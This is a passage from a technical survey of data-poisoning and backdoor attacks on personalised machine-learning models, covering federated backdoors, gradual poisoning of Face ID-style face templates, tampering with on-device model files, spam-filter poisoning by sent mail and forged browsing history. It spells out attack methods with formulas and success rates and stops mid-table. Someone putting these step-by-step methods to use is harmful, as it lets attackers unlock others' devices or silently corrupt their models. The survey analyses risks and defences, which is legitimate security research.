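The attacker must also be able to apply the trigger when the model is in use. PFedBA's trigger covered 6% of each photograph, 13% of each clothing picture and 20% of the features of each traffic sample. Covering 20% of the 43 activity features would mean changing about nine of them. An attacker who can edit the data can set those nine to any values, but one who can only tap or shake the phone can't control each one separately.

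Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bad-PFL*, build the trigger from natural features of the target class. According to *Bad-PFL*, hand-designed triggers tend not to persist in personal models because they never appear in the user's data. A personal model relies on the natural features to recognise the target class, so training on clean data tends to preserve the association that the attacker exploits. The attack also trains the trigger and the model together so that each reinforces the other. Fan and colleagues tested it on three datasets and found that it worked against various personalisation methods, including ones with added defences.

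In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) spread the trigger over the whole picture. A picture can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the zero-frequency part gives its average brightness. Their attack removes some of this part, adds random noise at selected frequencies and converts the result back into a picture. They argue that personalisation is less likely to erase such a broad change than a small patch. They compared their attack with Bad-PFL and with BadNet, the classic fixed-patch attack, using 100 clients, ten of them malicious.

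| Dataset | BadNet | Bad-PFL | DCInject (adaptive version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 94.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 94.9% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 92.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| House numbers | 97.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

The fixed patch did almost as well as the attacks designed for personalisation. This undermines the claim that personal models are naturally resistant, but it also makes it hard to show that DCInject survives retraining better. All the results in this table come from one method, FedBN, in which clients share everything except the layers that normalise the network's internal values. The attacker therefore controls nearly as much of the model as when clients share all of it.

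Lyu and colleagues measured a success rate of only 44% for an ordinary backdoor under FedBN on the ten-class photographs, less than half of BadNet's figure on the same dataset. The two experiments used different triggers and networks, which may explain some of the gap. The lower figure also looks odd, because FedBN and whole-model fine-tuning have the same accuracy and success rate to one decimal place in five of the seven rows in that part of their results. That would be a surprising coincidence if the code treated the two methods differently.

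DCInject's advantage is clearer when the defender tries to remove the backdoor. The I-BAU defence searches for small input changes that fool the model and trains it to resist them. It reduced BadNet's success rate from 98% to 59% on one network and to 10% on another. After the same defence, the adaptive version of DCInject still succeeded 90% of the time on the first network and 66% on the second, where a simpler version succeeded 89% of the time.

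None of the personalisation methods in these experiments reliably resists an attack designed for it. Per-FedAvg (HF) resisted best, but PFedBA still succeeded 83% of the time on network traffic and 84% on ten-class photographs. Without an attack, its personal models were also less accurate than fine-tuned ones, scoring 78% on those photographs compared with 90%.

### When users keep learning from each other

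Some systems, unlike the 2017 design, keep exchanging updates while they personalise, so a user's model can pick up new poison after the original download.

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in federated test-time adaptation. Each client adjusts its model to the inputs it receives in use, without true labels to correct mistakes, and the server regularly averages the clients' adjustments. One adaptation method, Tent, changes the parameters of the normalisation layers to make the model more confident in its predictions, while another, CoTTA, updates more parameters.

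A malicious client alters pictures in its own stream so that adapting to them damages the model. The client sees only the models the server sends out, and it estimates the next one from past versions. The altered pictures push the model to spread its probability over all the wrong classes. An extra constraint keeps the model's internal features for these pictures similar to those for clean ones, which should help the damage carry over to other clients.

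The threat model describes a single malicious client, but in the main experiment five of the ten clients were malicious and altered half of their pictures. The table shows accuracy on photographs distorted by noise, blur and similar effects, which the model had to sort into 100 classes.

| Adaptation method | Server combines updates? | Accuracy without attack | Honest clients' accuracy under attack |
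|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | No | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Tent | Yes | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| CoTTA | No | 66.2% | 61.7% |
| CoTTA | Yes | 65.9% | 50.7% |

The rows without aggregation are the control. Honest clients there receive nothing from malicious ones, so their accuracy shouldn't change, but it fell by 1.4 points with Tent and 4.5 with CoTTA. A model that didn't adapt also scored about one point lower for the honest clients than in the clean test, so the clean and attacked figures probably cover different clients or data, though that doesn't fully explain CoTTA's drop. Subtracting the control's losses still leaves a drop of about 11 points with either method, which seems to come from aggregation.

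The attack removes most or all of the benefit of adaptation. Honest clients would have scored 53.2% with a frozen model, which is only slightly less than they scored under attack with Tent and more than they scored with CoTTA. Two aggregation methods designed for personalisation, pFedGraph and FedAMP, gave almost the same results as plain averaging. The damage was much smaller on distorted photographs in only ten classes, where honest clients' accuracy with Tent fell from 81% to 78%.

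A different approach lets users train only with people whose data resemble their own. Hamed Haddadi, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, helped develop such a system, called P4, which has no central server. The first paper, *P4* (2024), assumed that clients follow the protocol and left malicious clients to future work. *Client Clustering Meets Knowledge Sharing* (Maheri, Herasymuk and Haddadi, 2025) added and tested defences against them.

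Each P4 client first trains briefly on its own data, then compares its parameters with those of some randomly chosen clients and joins a group of similar ones. Within the group, it trains two models. The local one stays on the device, and the other, called the proxy, takes part in aggregation. The local model $\phi$ learns from its owner's labels and from the proxy $\theta$ by minimising

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{CE}(\phi) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\phi \,\Vert\, \theta)$$

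CE is the ordinary loss on the labels, and KL measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ on the user's data. The weight $\beta$ works much like $\lambda$ in Ditto, and setting it to zero makes training entirely local. But Ditto pulls the personal parameters towards the shared ones, whereas P4 matches only the outputs, and only on the user's own inputs. If those inputs don't contain the trigger, the local model isn't directly trained to copy the proxy's response to it. This should make P4 harder to backdoor than ordinary fine-tuning, at least with an artificial trigger, but Maheri and colleagues didn't test backdoors.

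They tested label flipping and three crude forms of update poisoning, in which malicious clients sent zeros, random values or parameters moved in the wrong direction. Attackers who misbehaved from the start did little harm, because most of them ended up in groups with one another. Those who behaved honestly until the groups had formed did much more harm. The researchers then added an outlier filter and a filter based on Krum to the aggregation. (They call the pair "secure aggregation", but it doesn't hide anyone's updates.) With both filters, accuracy stayed within ten points of that of an ideal defence given the identity of every malicious client, for up to 50% malicious clients with label flipping, 40% with random values and 30% with the other two attacks.

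An average over all users may hide badly damaged groups. Maheri and colleagues note that Krum works well only if a group of $n$ has fewer than $(n-2)/2$ malicious members. Their accuracy tests used groups of eight on two datasets and groups of four on the third, so Krum could handle at most two malicious members in the larger groups and none in the smaller ones. If 30% of all clients are malicious and hide it until the groups have formed, about 45% of groups of eight would contain at least three malicious members.

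*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) shows that backdoors can spread without a server, in systems where clients train directly with each other. It warns that an attacker who breaks into one hospital could poison the models of every other hospital in the network. As a first defence, it proposes separate limits on the size of a client's own model update and the size of its peers' updates, but leaves open how well these would work against an attacker who knows about them.

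### What decides how much poison remains

For a parameter that starts at a distance $d_0$ from the value that best fits the user's data, $t$ gradient steps leave a distance of

$$d_t = (1-\eta h)^t\, d_0$$

as long as the curvature $h$ stays constant. The type of attack largely determines $h$. It is high when the user's own samples contradict the poison and close to zero when the poison affects only triggered inputs. In a frozen layer, all of the poison remains.

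Local data and the learning rate determine how quickly the rest disappears. The 2017 design takes one step per window, so 20 windows give 20 steps per pass. The curvatures in this table are illustrative.

| Windows | Passes | Learning rate | Curvature | Poison remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 98% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.001 | 1 | 67% |
| 90 | 20 | 0.001 | 1 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.01 | 1 | 2% |
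| 90 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 98% |

More data helps by adding training steps and covering more kinds of movement, but the experiments provide little direct evidence on the effects of local data or the learning rate. Lyu and colleagues varied the number of clients from 50 to 200, which would cut each client's share of the clothing pictures from 1,200 to 300 if the whole training set were divided among them. PFedBA stayed above 70% throughout, but the test didn't isolate the effect of local data. None of these studies reports varying the learning rate on its own.

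Raising the learning rate also removes more of what the shared model learned from honest volunteers, because the formula applies equally to that. Users with few labelled windows have the most to gain from the shared model but are the least able to correct it.

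## What can an attacker with access to the device do to the personal model?

An attacker with access to the device needs very few corrupt samples, because a personal model learns from little data. Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues relied on attackers needing that access and left the device's security outside the scope of their method. But access can be as limited as standing in front of a phone's camera, which in simulations of face recognition was often enough to teach the system a second face.

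### Four levels of access

An attacker near the sensor can choose an input but can't access anything stored on the phone. This gives the attacker little influence in the 2017 design, because the owner still supplies the label. The attacker has far more influence over a system that labels its own inputs, because any input the system accepts also gets the label the attacker wants.

Someone who briefly uses the unlocked phone can supply labels as well. The activity app prompts for the user's current activity but can't verify who answers. In ten minutes, an attacker can label 60 windows, three times as many as the average personal model needed to overtake the shared one in the 2017 experiment.

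On a phone, the operating system gives each app its own private storage, so a malicious app with ordinary permissions can't open the activity app's stored windows or its model. It could still run the vibration motor while the activity app records, or add pictures to a photo library from which another model learns. Desktop computers usually separate programs less strictly, and an ordinary program can often change any file its user can change. The document-sorting task in the 2017 proposal would run on such a computer.

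An attacker with full control of the operating system can rewrite everything the system can reach. The main exception is data in separate hardware. Apple's devices store face data in the Secure Enclave, a processor that runs its own software and, according to AppleInsider, keeps its integrity even if an attacker has compromised the operating system.

| Access | Inputs | Labels | Stored training data | Model file |
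|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence at a sensor | Yes, within physical limits | Only if the system labels its own inputs | No | No |
| Brief use of the unlocked device | Yes | Yes, by answering prompts | Only what the app lets a user edit | No |
| Malicious app, ordinary permissions | A few, indirectly | Only by tricking the owner | Rarely on a phone, often on a desktop | Rarely on a phone, often on a desktop |
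| Full control of the operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside separate hardware | Yes, outside separate hardware |

### Ten samples out of twenty

The training set for the 2017 shared model held roughly 4,210 windows from 34 volunteers. Ten corrupt windows would make up 0.24% of that set, but half of the training set on a phone that trains on 20 windows. To corrupt half of the shared set, an attacker would need all the training windows of about 17 volunteers.

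The learning rate on the device was 50 times smaller than in the cloud, which might seem to cancel much of this advantage. But the cloud training averaged the gradient over the whole pool, while the phone took a full step for every window. In one pass through the data, each window's gradient therefore has a weight of

$$\frac{0.05}{4210} \approx 0.000012 \ \text{ in the cloud}, \qquad 0.001 \ \text{ on the device}$$

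A corrupt window of data on the phone affects the personal model about 84 times as much as the same window in the pooled volunteer data affects the shared model, if both models train for the same number of passes.

The attacker may need fewer than ten falsely labeled windows. Standing makes up 4.6% of the WISDM windows, so a typical set of 20 contains about one correctly labeled standing window, and two windows falsely labeled "sitting" outnumber it. Walking is harder to attack because the same set contains about eight correctly labeled walking windows.

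The false labels also have to overcome the predictions the personal model inherited from the shared model. Suppose the shared model gives a standing window a 98% probability of standing and 2% of sitting. If only the two activities' constants changed, it would take about 2,400 steps with the label "sitting" to make sitting the more likely prediction. With ten corrupt windows, that would take around 240 passes, well within the limit of 1,000, and changes to the network's other parameters would speed it up. With only two corrupt windows, the same calculation gives about 1,200 passes, which is over the limit, so outnumbering the honest window isn't always enough.

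Early stopping could interrupt the attack, depending on which windows the phone holds out. If the held-out windows are correctly labeled and include some recorded while standing, accuracy on them falls as the poison takes effect, and training stops. If the phone picks them at random from its stored windows, half of which are corrupt, about half of the held-out windows will be corrupt too, and the phone may keep training because the model is getting better at predicting the false labels.

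### How a stored face learns

Researchers have studied this kind of attack most closely in face recognition, which also has a shared part and a personal part. The developer trains a neural network on many people's faces, and the network stays fixed on the device. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar lists. During setup, the phone stores the lists for the owner's face as a template. It later unlocks for any face whose list is close enough to the template.

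Because faces change, some systems update the template with pictures taken in daily use. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes how Face ID does this. Apple trained the shared networks on more than a billion images, including infrared and depth images from people who agreed to take part in its studies. The personal part is the stored face data, which Face ID can add to in two ways.

After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new face data for a limited number of further matches if the quality is good enough. The label is the phone's own classification of the face as its owner's. After a near miss, if the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another picture and adds it to the stored data. The passcode then serves as the label, although entering it only proves that the person knows it. Face ID discards this data after a limited number of matches too, or earlier if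 the user stops matching against it.

Soon after the iPhone X went on sale in November 2017, several families found that relatives could unlock each other's phones. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) describes two brothers, only one of whom had registered his face. Face ID at first rejected the other brother, but began to accept him after he had entered the passcode several times following failed attempts. MSPoweruser's *The iPhone X's Face ID thinks these two brothers are the same* put the number of passcode entries at about four. Another man, Salavat Khanov, told Cult of Mac that he had used a phone registered to his brother for a few hours, entering the passcode each time, until it gradually began to recognise him.

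These are accidental examples of poisoning through brief use of a device. The relatives supplied both the input and the label, and a few samples were enough. But the relatives already looked like the owners, and the template accepts a new face only if it nearly matches, so a stranger with the passcode would need a disguise.

In a third case, Korosec (2017) reported in *Mom’s iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old’s Face* that a boy had unlocked his mother's new phone. It unlocked at his first glance, just after she had set it up, so the case began with an ordinary false match, not poisoning. After his mother registered her face again, he could no longer unlock the phone, according to MacRumors. iPhone in Canada's *Video Shows 10-Year Old Bypassing Face ID on Mom’s iPhone X* (2017) adds that, by the family's account, nobody had entered the passcode, and that the phone seemed to learn the boy's face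 after a few successes. If so, the phone was using its own false matches as examples of his mother's face. However, the family couldn't see inside the template, and changes in lighting or angle could also explain why he got in more easily.

### Experiments on poisoning face templates

In 2012 Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, showed how an attacker could do this deliberately. Their system stored the average $c$ of ten pictures of each person, expressed as lists of numbers. Whenever a new picture $x$ was close enough to $c$, the system moved the average towards it:

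$$c' = c + \frac{x - c}{n}$$

The attacker holds printed pictures up to the camera. Each lies on the straight line between the victim's face and the attacker's, as far along it as the system will tolerate. Let $D$ be the distance between the two faces and $d$ the greatest distance at which the system still accepts an update. With $n$ fixed at 10, each picture moves the average by $d/n$, so replacing the victim's face takes about

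$$n\,\frac{D}{d}$$

pictures. If the system instead keeps every old picture, $n$ grows with each update and later pictures count for less. The attacker then needs about

$$n\left(e^{D/d} - 1\right)$$

For $D = 2d$, the attack takes 20 pictures in the first case and 64 in the second. In both cases the number is proportional to $n$, so a template built from fewer pictures is easier to poison. A system that forgets old pictures quickly adapts better to its owner's ageing face, but it is also easier to poison.

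The researchers tested all 1,560 pairings of attacker and victim among 40 people, using 60 webcam pictures of each person. Before the attack, the system accepted an attacker's real face about 1% of the time. With $n$ fixed, that rate rose to between 10% and 20% after five fake pictures, and to nearly 50% for most victims after ten. The victims noticed little at first, but after ten fakes the system also rejected most victims much more often. Keeping all the old pictures slowed the attack but did not stop it. Starting from five pictures instead of ten halved the number of fakes the attacker needed.

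The test favoured these attackers. They knew the victim's template and the system's thresholds, and no genuine pictures arrived during the attack to pull the average back. The system was also poor, recognising several of its users less than half the time. A year later, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013), in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, found that the attack also worked with several templates per person, with other ways of matching faces, and with attackers who knew less.

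*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tests an attack on modern neural networks by a weaker attacker, who has access only to the camera and a single photograph of the victim. The attacker wears glasses with coloured frames, whose pattern makes the network represent the attacker's face as similar to the victim's. Once the system has accepted that face and added it to the template, the attacker can switch to a pair that disguises them less, and repeat this until they can unlock the device without glasses.

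The researchers simulated this for 1,000 pairs of people and three networks, with ten photographs in each victim's template. They counted an attack as a success once the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the range across the three networks when the system treats old and new pictures equally.

| How the system compares a new face | After 1 poisoned picture | After 3 | After 10 |
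|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the most similar stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a boundary learned around the stored pictures | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

An average dilutes each poisoned picture with ten honest ones, but a system that looks only for the most similar picture doesn't dilute it, so a single poisoned picture can bring the attacker within range. Giving recent pictures more weight also helped the attacker, and with averages it raised the success rate after three pictures to between 55% and 86%.

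The system kept all the honest pictures, so its error rates for the victim and for other people hardly changed, which makes the attack hard to notice. The attacker also has to avoid too many rejections, because a phone may then demand a passcode. Apple's 2017 *FaceID Security Guide* sets that limit at five failed matches. The simulated attackers practised on other people's photographs and so learned to choose glasses that the system accepted about 80% of the time.

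An attacker who didn't know which network the system used, and had to practise on a different one, succeeded in only about 15% of cases. Most of the other attempts failed because the system never accepted the disguised face.

Real phones would probably be harder to fool than the simulated system. The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, and their system had no check for disguises. Face ID uses infrared and depth images, which coloured frames might not affect in the same way, and Apple trained a separate network to detect masks and photographs. The simulated system also kept every accepted picture permanently. The researchers compared this to Face ID, but Apple now says that new data expires, so an attacker would have to renew the poison in a real template.

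Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a fix, based on the fact that poisoned pictures all pull the template towards one particular face. For two updates in a row, $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$, the system computes the cosine of the angle between their directions from the average $c$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(x_i - c)\cdot(x_{i+1} - c)}{\lVert x_i - c\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1} - c\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that both updates point in nearly the same direction. The check caught more than 99% of attacks by the time the second poisoned picture was submitted. At that point, the system accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time. But the check also flagged about 5% to 8% of honest pairs of updates, and 11% to 15% when the owner wore glasses or sunglasses, because eyewear also shifts the picture in a consistent direction. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the check. A real attacker might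 vary the direction of the updates, or let the owner unlock the phone between two poisoned pictures.

### Why encryption doesn't stop an active attacker

Encrypting the stored windows protects them from a thief who copies the phone's storage. But training needs readable data, so the phone has to decrypt the windows each time it retrains, and an attacker with sufficient rights can change them then. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, conclude for the same reason that encrypting stored data can't prevent poisoning on a compromised client. Training directly on encrypted data would close this gap, but they describe it as still at an early stage. Encryption also doesn't keep out samples that are already false when they arrive, such as a wrong answer to the app's prompt.

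The phone also has to keep the key somewhere, and ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) shows how this can go wrong. The German security company studied the system that lets employees sign in to company computers with their faces. Windows encrypts the stored face templates, but it has to read them before anyone has signed in, so everything needed to work out the key is on the computer. An administrator can therefore decrypt the templates and change them. In their first demonstration, the researchers swapped the identities attached to two users' templates, and each user's face then opened the other's account.

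ERNW argues that moving the key to a security chip wouldn't solve this, because the computer must be able to use the chip without a secret from the user, and an attacker could do the same. A phone that retrains its personal model while the owner sleeps would have the same problem. In Windows, a key that depended on the face itself would help, but Microsoft would have to redesign much of the system. ERNW expected Microsoft not to fix the flaw, partly because the attack has several prerequisites and partly because Windows already offers an optional protection, Enhanced Sign-in Security. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published the full 170-page analysis in July 2026, according to ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business Full Report Has Been Released* (2026).

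### Tampering with the model file

An attacker who wants to alter a model file usually has to read it first, and many apps make that easy. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602, or 41%, stored their models without encryption. The researchers then ran apps with encrypted models on their own phone and searched its memory for the decrypted models. This worked for 66% of them. Because developers often license the same model, 18 extracted models accounted for 347 apps.

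The study measured how easily someone can copy a model from their own phone, not how easily they can change one on someone else's. Android checks the developer's signature when it installs an app, so an attacker would have to persuade the victim to install an altered copy of the app with a different signature, or control the victim's phone. An attacker can still use a copied model to design triggers.

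*DeepPayload* (2021) demonstrated a backdoor that needs neither training data nor retraining. The attack adds a small trigger detector to the finished model, along with a switch that changes the output when the detector finds the trigger. It worked on 54 apps from Google Play, some of them popular or important for security. Retraining would probably not remove such a backdoor, since retraining adjusts a model's parameters without taking out any of its parts.

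Anyone who inspects the model's structure can see the extra parts. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) avoids this by turning the extracted file back into a trainable model and putting the backdoor into its existing parameters. *MalModel* (2024) instead hides ordinary malware in the parameters. One 4.73 MB model could hold 2.09 MB of malware and lose only 0.4% of its accuracy. The attack succeeded on 24 of 58 apps.

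The models altered in these studies were ones that developers ship with their apps, and a developer can publish a checksum that a phone can use to check its copy. A personal model has no published checksum because it is different on every phone and changes each time it retrains. The phone could record its own checksum after each retraining, but an attacker with full control could replace that too.

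### Why poison a device you already control?

In 2017 iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID* argued that the brothers had trained the phone rather than fooled it, and that anyone who knows the passcode already has more access than Face ID could give. Lovisotto and colleagues accept a version of this argument. An attacker who could feed digital pictures straight into the system could log in with a picture of the owner at any time, so they would not need to poison the template.

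The objection is mostly right for an attacker with lasting control of the whole operating system, who can read the owner's recordings and change what the activity app displays without touching the model. It doesn't apply to an attacker at the sensor, who has no such control. For attackers with a level of access between these two, the value of poisoning the model depends on what they gain from it after their access ends.

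If the owner changes the passcode, a brother who has borrowed the phone can no longer unlock it with the old one. But Apple doesn't list a passcode change among the events that make Face ID discard new face data, so his face might still unlock the phone until those data expire.

The activity app could keep poison for much longer. If the phone stores its labelled windows, it will reuse corrupt ones every time it retrains the model. They could even survive an update, because the phone would download a clean shared model and then personalise it with the same corrupt windows. Removing the malware that planted them wouldn't remove the windows. If the phone trains on each window once and then deletes it, later honest data can repair some of the damage. When Wei and colleagues tested federated learning on small photographs, the effect of poisoning wore off if it stopped after the first 120 of 200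 rounds, but poisoning in the last 60 rounds still affected the finished model.

Poisoned data is also easier to hide than a program that has to keep running. A false "sitting" label looks like the owner's mistake, and the app's code is unchanged, whereas stealing data may require the attacker to keep a connection open. Poisoning is harder to hide if it makes the model noticeably worse, so this advantage applies mainly to attacks on rare movements or particular triggers.

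An attacker also can't achieve some goals by stealing data. Recordings stolen from a fall detector reveal where its owner has been, but stealing them doesn't stop the detector from calling for help. The attacker could switch the detector off, but the owner might notice. If the attacker instead poisons the training data so that the detector learns to treat one kind of fall as sitting down, it still appears to work.

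The person who controls a device may also want something that belongs to someone else. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, ERNW's researchers went beyond swapping identities and planted a new face, as they describe in another post on Windows Hello for Business. According to TechSpot, one of them registered his face on a separate laptop and extracted the template, which they then injected into the target computer. This required administrator rights there, but the planted face opened a colleague's company account, which those rights alone don't include. An administrator could also wait for the colleague to sign in and misuse the open session, but a planted face makes waiting unnecessary.

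## Can a personal model be poisoned from a distance?

An attacker can poison some personal models without touching the device, because those models learn partly from things that other people send. The 2017 proposal claimed that corrupting a personal model requires access to the user's device. That claim holds up well for the proposal's activity app, where the owner makes and labels the movements, but it is much weaker for the document sorter, which might learn from emails.

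### What a remote attack requires

To poison a personal model from a distance, an outsider must be able to add inputs to the stream the model learns from and predict how the owner or the system will label them.

Prediction matters because, as in the clean-label example, a label to which the model already assigns a high probability changes it very little. Suppose a stranger sends an email that a filter rates as spam with probability $p$, and the owner marks it as spam with probability $q$. On average, a gradient step moves the constant for spam in proportion to $q - p$. The stranger needs an input whose label will differ from the model's prediction, and has to know in advance which way it will differ. The ideal email is made of ordinary office words, so that $p$ is low, but is still almost certain to be marked as spam by the owner, so that $q$ is close to 1.

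| System | What an outsider can send | What supplies the label | What the attack changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Any email | The user or the filter | Word scores |
| Viewing, search or shopping history | Requests from the user's own browser | The service, which treats each request as a sign of interest | Stored history |
| Model that adapts while in use | Pictures or other inputs | The model's own predictions, if it uses labels at all | Normalisation statistics and some parameters |
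| AI assistant with a memory | Emails, web pages, documents | The assistant, which decides what to save | Stored text |
| Activity app from 2017 | Almost nothing | The owner | Parameters |

Self-updating face recognition also labels its own inputs, but there the attacker has to stand in front of the camera.

### Poisoning a spam filter by sending mail

The attack on the SpamBayes filter mentioned earlier comes from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues. Its main condition, which they called the "contamination assumption", is that the attacker can get some messages into the victim's training data. They also assumed that the attacker could write any message body but no headers, and that every attack message would count as spam in training.

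The attacker can easily predict that label because the messages really are spam. A victim who labels mail by hand will mark them as spam, and a filter that periodically retrains on all incoming mail will include them anyway. Some filters retrain only on their own mistakes, so the attacker has to write spam that they currently let through.

SpamBayes counts words instead of taking gradient steps. Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(v)$ and $N_H(v)$ the numbers of those that contain the word $v$. The word's raw spam score is

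$$P_S(v) = \frac{N_S(v)/N_S}{N_S(v)/N_S + N_H(v)/N_H}$$

Take a mailbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, in which "agenda" appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages that all contain "agenda", the score rises to 0.91. A more common word, found in 100 legitimate messages and ten spam ones, goes from 0.09 to 0.52. Rare words are the easiest to corrupt because few honest messages vouch for them. (SpamBayes also pulls each score towards a default value, but only slightly once it has seen a word several times.)

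Adding words to an attack message doesn't weaken its effect on the words already in it, so the best message for general damage contains every word the victim might receive. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and then with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which included slang and common misspellings. When they added 101 attack messages made from the Usenet words to a training set of 10,000 messages, about 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

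The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2%, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, the attacker would therefore have supplied about three quarters of the text in the training set.

The attack that blocks one particular email needs much less text. For example, a company could try to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its staff. The researchers tested this attack on 20 target emails and a mailbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The customer might never notice, because they can't tell a blocked email from one that was never sent.

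The experiments modelled an organisation that trains one filter on everyone's mail. Nelson and colleagues thought the attacks would probably work equally well on a personal filter. The formula supports this view because the score depends on proportions, so an attack that takes 101 messages against a mailbox of 10,000 should take about ten against one of 1,000.

Mail filtering has since moved largely to big providers, whose models learn from many users at once. A hundred messages to one address would hardly affect such a model. Spammers have instead attacked the shared model by reporting their own spam as legitimate, which Bursztein described happening at Gmail.

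The 2008 method still matters for small models that learn from one person's incoming text, which would include the 2017 document sorter if it trained on email. If such a sorter groups documents without asking the owner, the sender chooses the words it learns from, and no label from the owner interferes with the attack. When the owner files each document by hand, the sender has to guess which folder the owner will choose, which isn't hard for a document that looks like an invoice.

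### Adding false clicks to someone's history

Online services use records of what each user watches, searches for and buys to personalise what they show. In 2013, Xing, Meng and colleagues showed in *Take This Personally* that a web page could add entries to these records without the user's knowledge. The user only had to visit the page for hidden code to make the browser send requests to YouTube, Google or Amazon. The browser attached the user's cookies as usual, so the service recorded the requests as the user's own activity. This attack, called cross-site request forgery, requires neither malware nor a flaw in the browser.

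On YouTube, the page sent two hidden requests for each video, one reporting that the user had started it and another that they had watched it for a long time. To promote a video, the attacker added other videos that people tended to watch together with it. Adding the promoted video itself wouldn't have worked, because YouTube didn't recommend videos that a user had already seen.

If no such videos existed, the attacker could create the link. The researchers uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. After fewer than 70 views of each, adding the first video to a new account's history was enough to make YouTube recommend the second. This version of the attack corrupts both stages of personalisation, first the viewing patterns that YouTube learns from everyone and then one person's history.

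| Service | Success on new accounts | Success with real users | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | All 100 channels tested | 14 of 22 people | Not measured, but two-week-old views still counted |
| Google results, based on recent searches | 44% of first-page results moved up | 97% of the attacks that had worked on new accounts | Ten minutes or four searches |
| Google results, based on long-term history | 17% of first-page results moved up | 78% of the attacks that had worked on new accounts | 72% of 100 promoted pages stayed up after 60 more searches |
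| Amazon recommendations | About 78% of bestsellers | Not tested | Until newer activity replaced the false entries |

The 17% figure understates the difficulty of the lasting attack on Google, because the researchers tried 25 different sets of 25 search terms for each web page and kept the most effective one. Fewer than 1% of web pages on the second or third page of results reached the first page and stayed there. On Amazon, unpopular products were harder to promote because few customers had bought them together with anything else.

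Xing and colleagues looked more closely at ten of the YouTube users and found that those with longer viewing histories generally resisted the attack better. But one person who had watched almost 3,500 videos still saw a promoted video nearly 80% of the time.

Google and YouTube kept the histories on their own servers, so an attacker had no reason to break into the user's device. Amazon kept the latest searches and product views in cookies in the user's browser. This personal data was on the device, much as in the 2017 design, but a stranger's web page could still change it because the browser accepted instructions from any site the user visited.

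These attacks changed a list that a shared recommendation system reads. They didn't change the parameters of a personal model, although a personal model trained on the same list would learn from the false entries.

The success rates describe the services as they were in 2013. Xing and colleagues pointed out that a service could block the attack by requiring each request to carry a token that only its own pages supply, though it would then collect less data from other sites. Since 2020, Chrome has by default withheld a site's cookies from most requests that other sites trigger in the background, unless the site that set them opts out.

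### Models that adapt to whatever arrives

Test-time adaptation, in which a model learns from the unlabelled inputs it receives while in use, doesn't have to be federated. Iftee and colleagues note that some methods need little computation, which makes them attractive for personalising a model on each device. A phone could use such a method to adapt an image classifier to its owner's camera and surroundings, and the pictures it adapts to might include some sent by other people.

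Many methods process pictures in batches and recompute the network's normalisation statistics for each batch. A normalisation layer subtracts the batch's average from every internal value and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose one such value averages 0 over honest pictures, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 malicious pictures in a batch of 200 each produce a value of 20. The batch average becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 4.5. The layer then turns an honest picture's value of 1 into 0, although nobody has altered that picture.

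Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, turned this into a targeted attack. The attacker picks one harmless picture and a wrong label, then adjusts the malicious pictures until the model gives the chosen picture that label. On distorted photographs from the ImageNet collection, ten malicious pictures in a batch of 200 succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the model used. Five succeeded in 58% to 81%. On small photographs in ten classes, the attack needed 40 malicious pictures to reach similar rates.

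The attacker in this experiment knew the model's current parameters and could read every other picture in the batch. On a personal phone, that would require the same access that the 2017 claim is about. Most of the damage was also temporary, because the main version of the attack exploited only the normalisation statistics, which the model recomputes for the next batch, and did not target the parameter updates that carry over. Wu and colleagues add that methods that adapt to each picture separately avoid the problem but usually perform worse.

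Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, repeated the test with a less privileged attacker, who has the original model but can't see the adapted one or anyone else's pictures. In the two-stage design, any user who has downloaded the shared model is in this position. Su and colleagues also devised two stronger attacks. The table shows the error rates of four methods on small distorted photographs in ten classes. A model that didn't adapt got 44% of these photographs wrong.

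| Adaptation method | No attack | 2023 attack under the new rules | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
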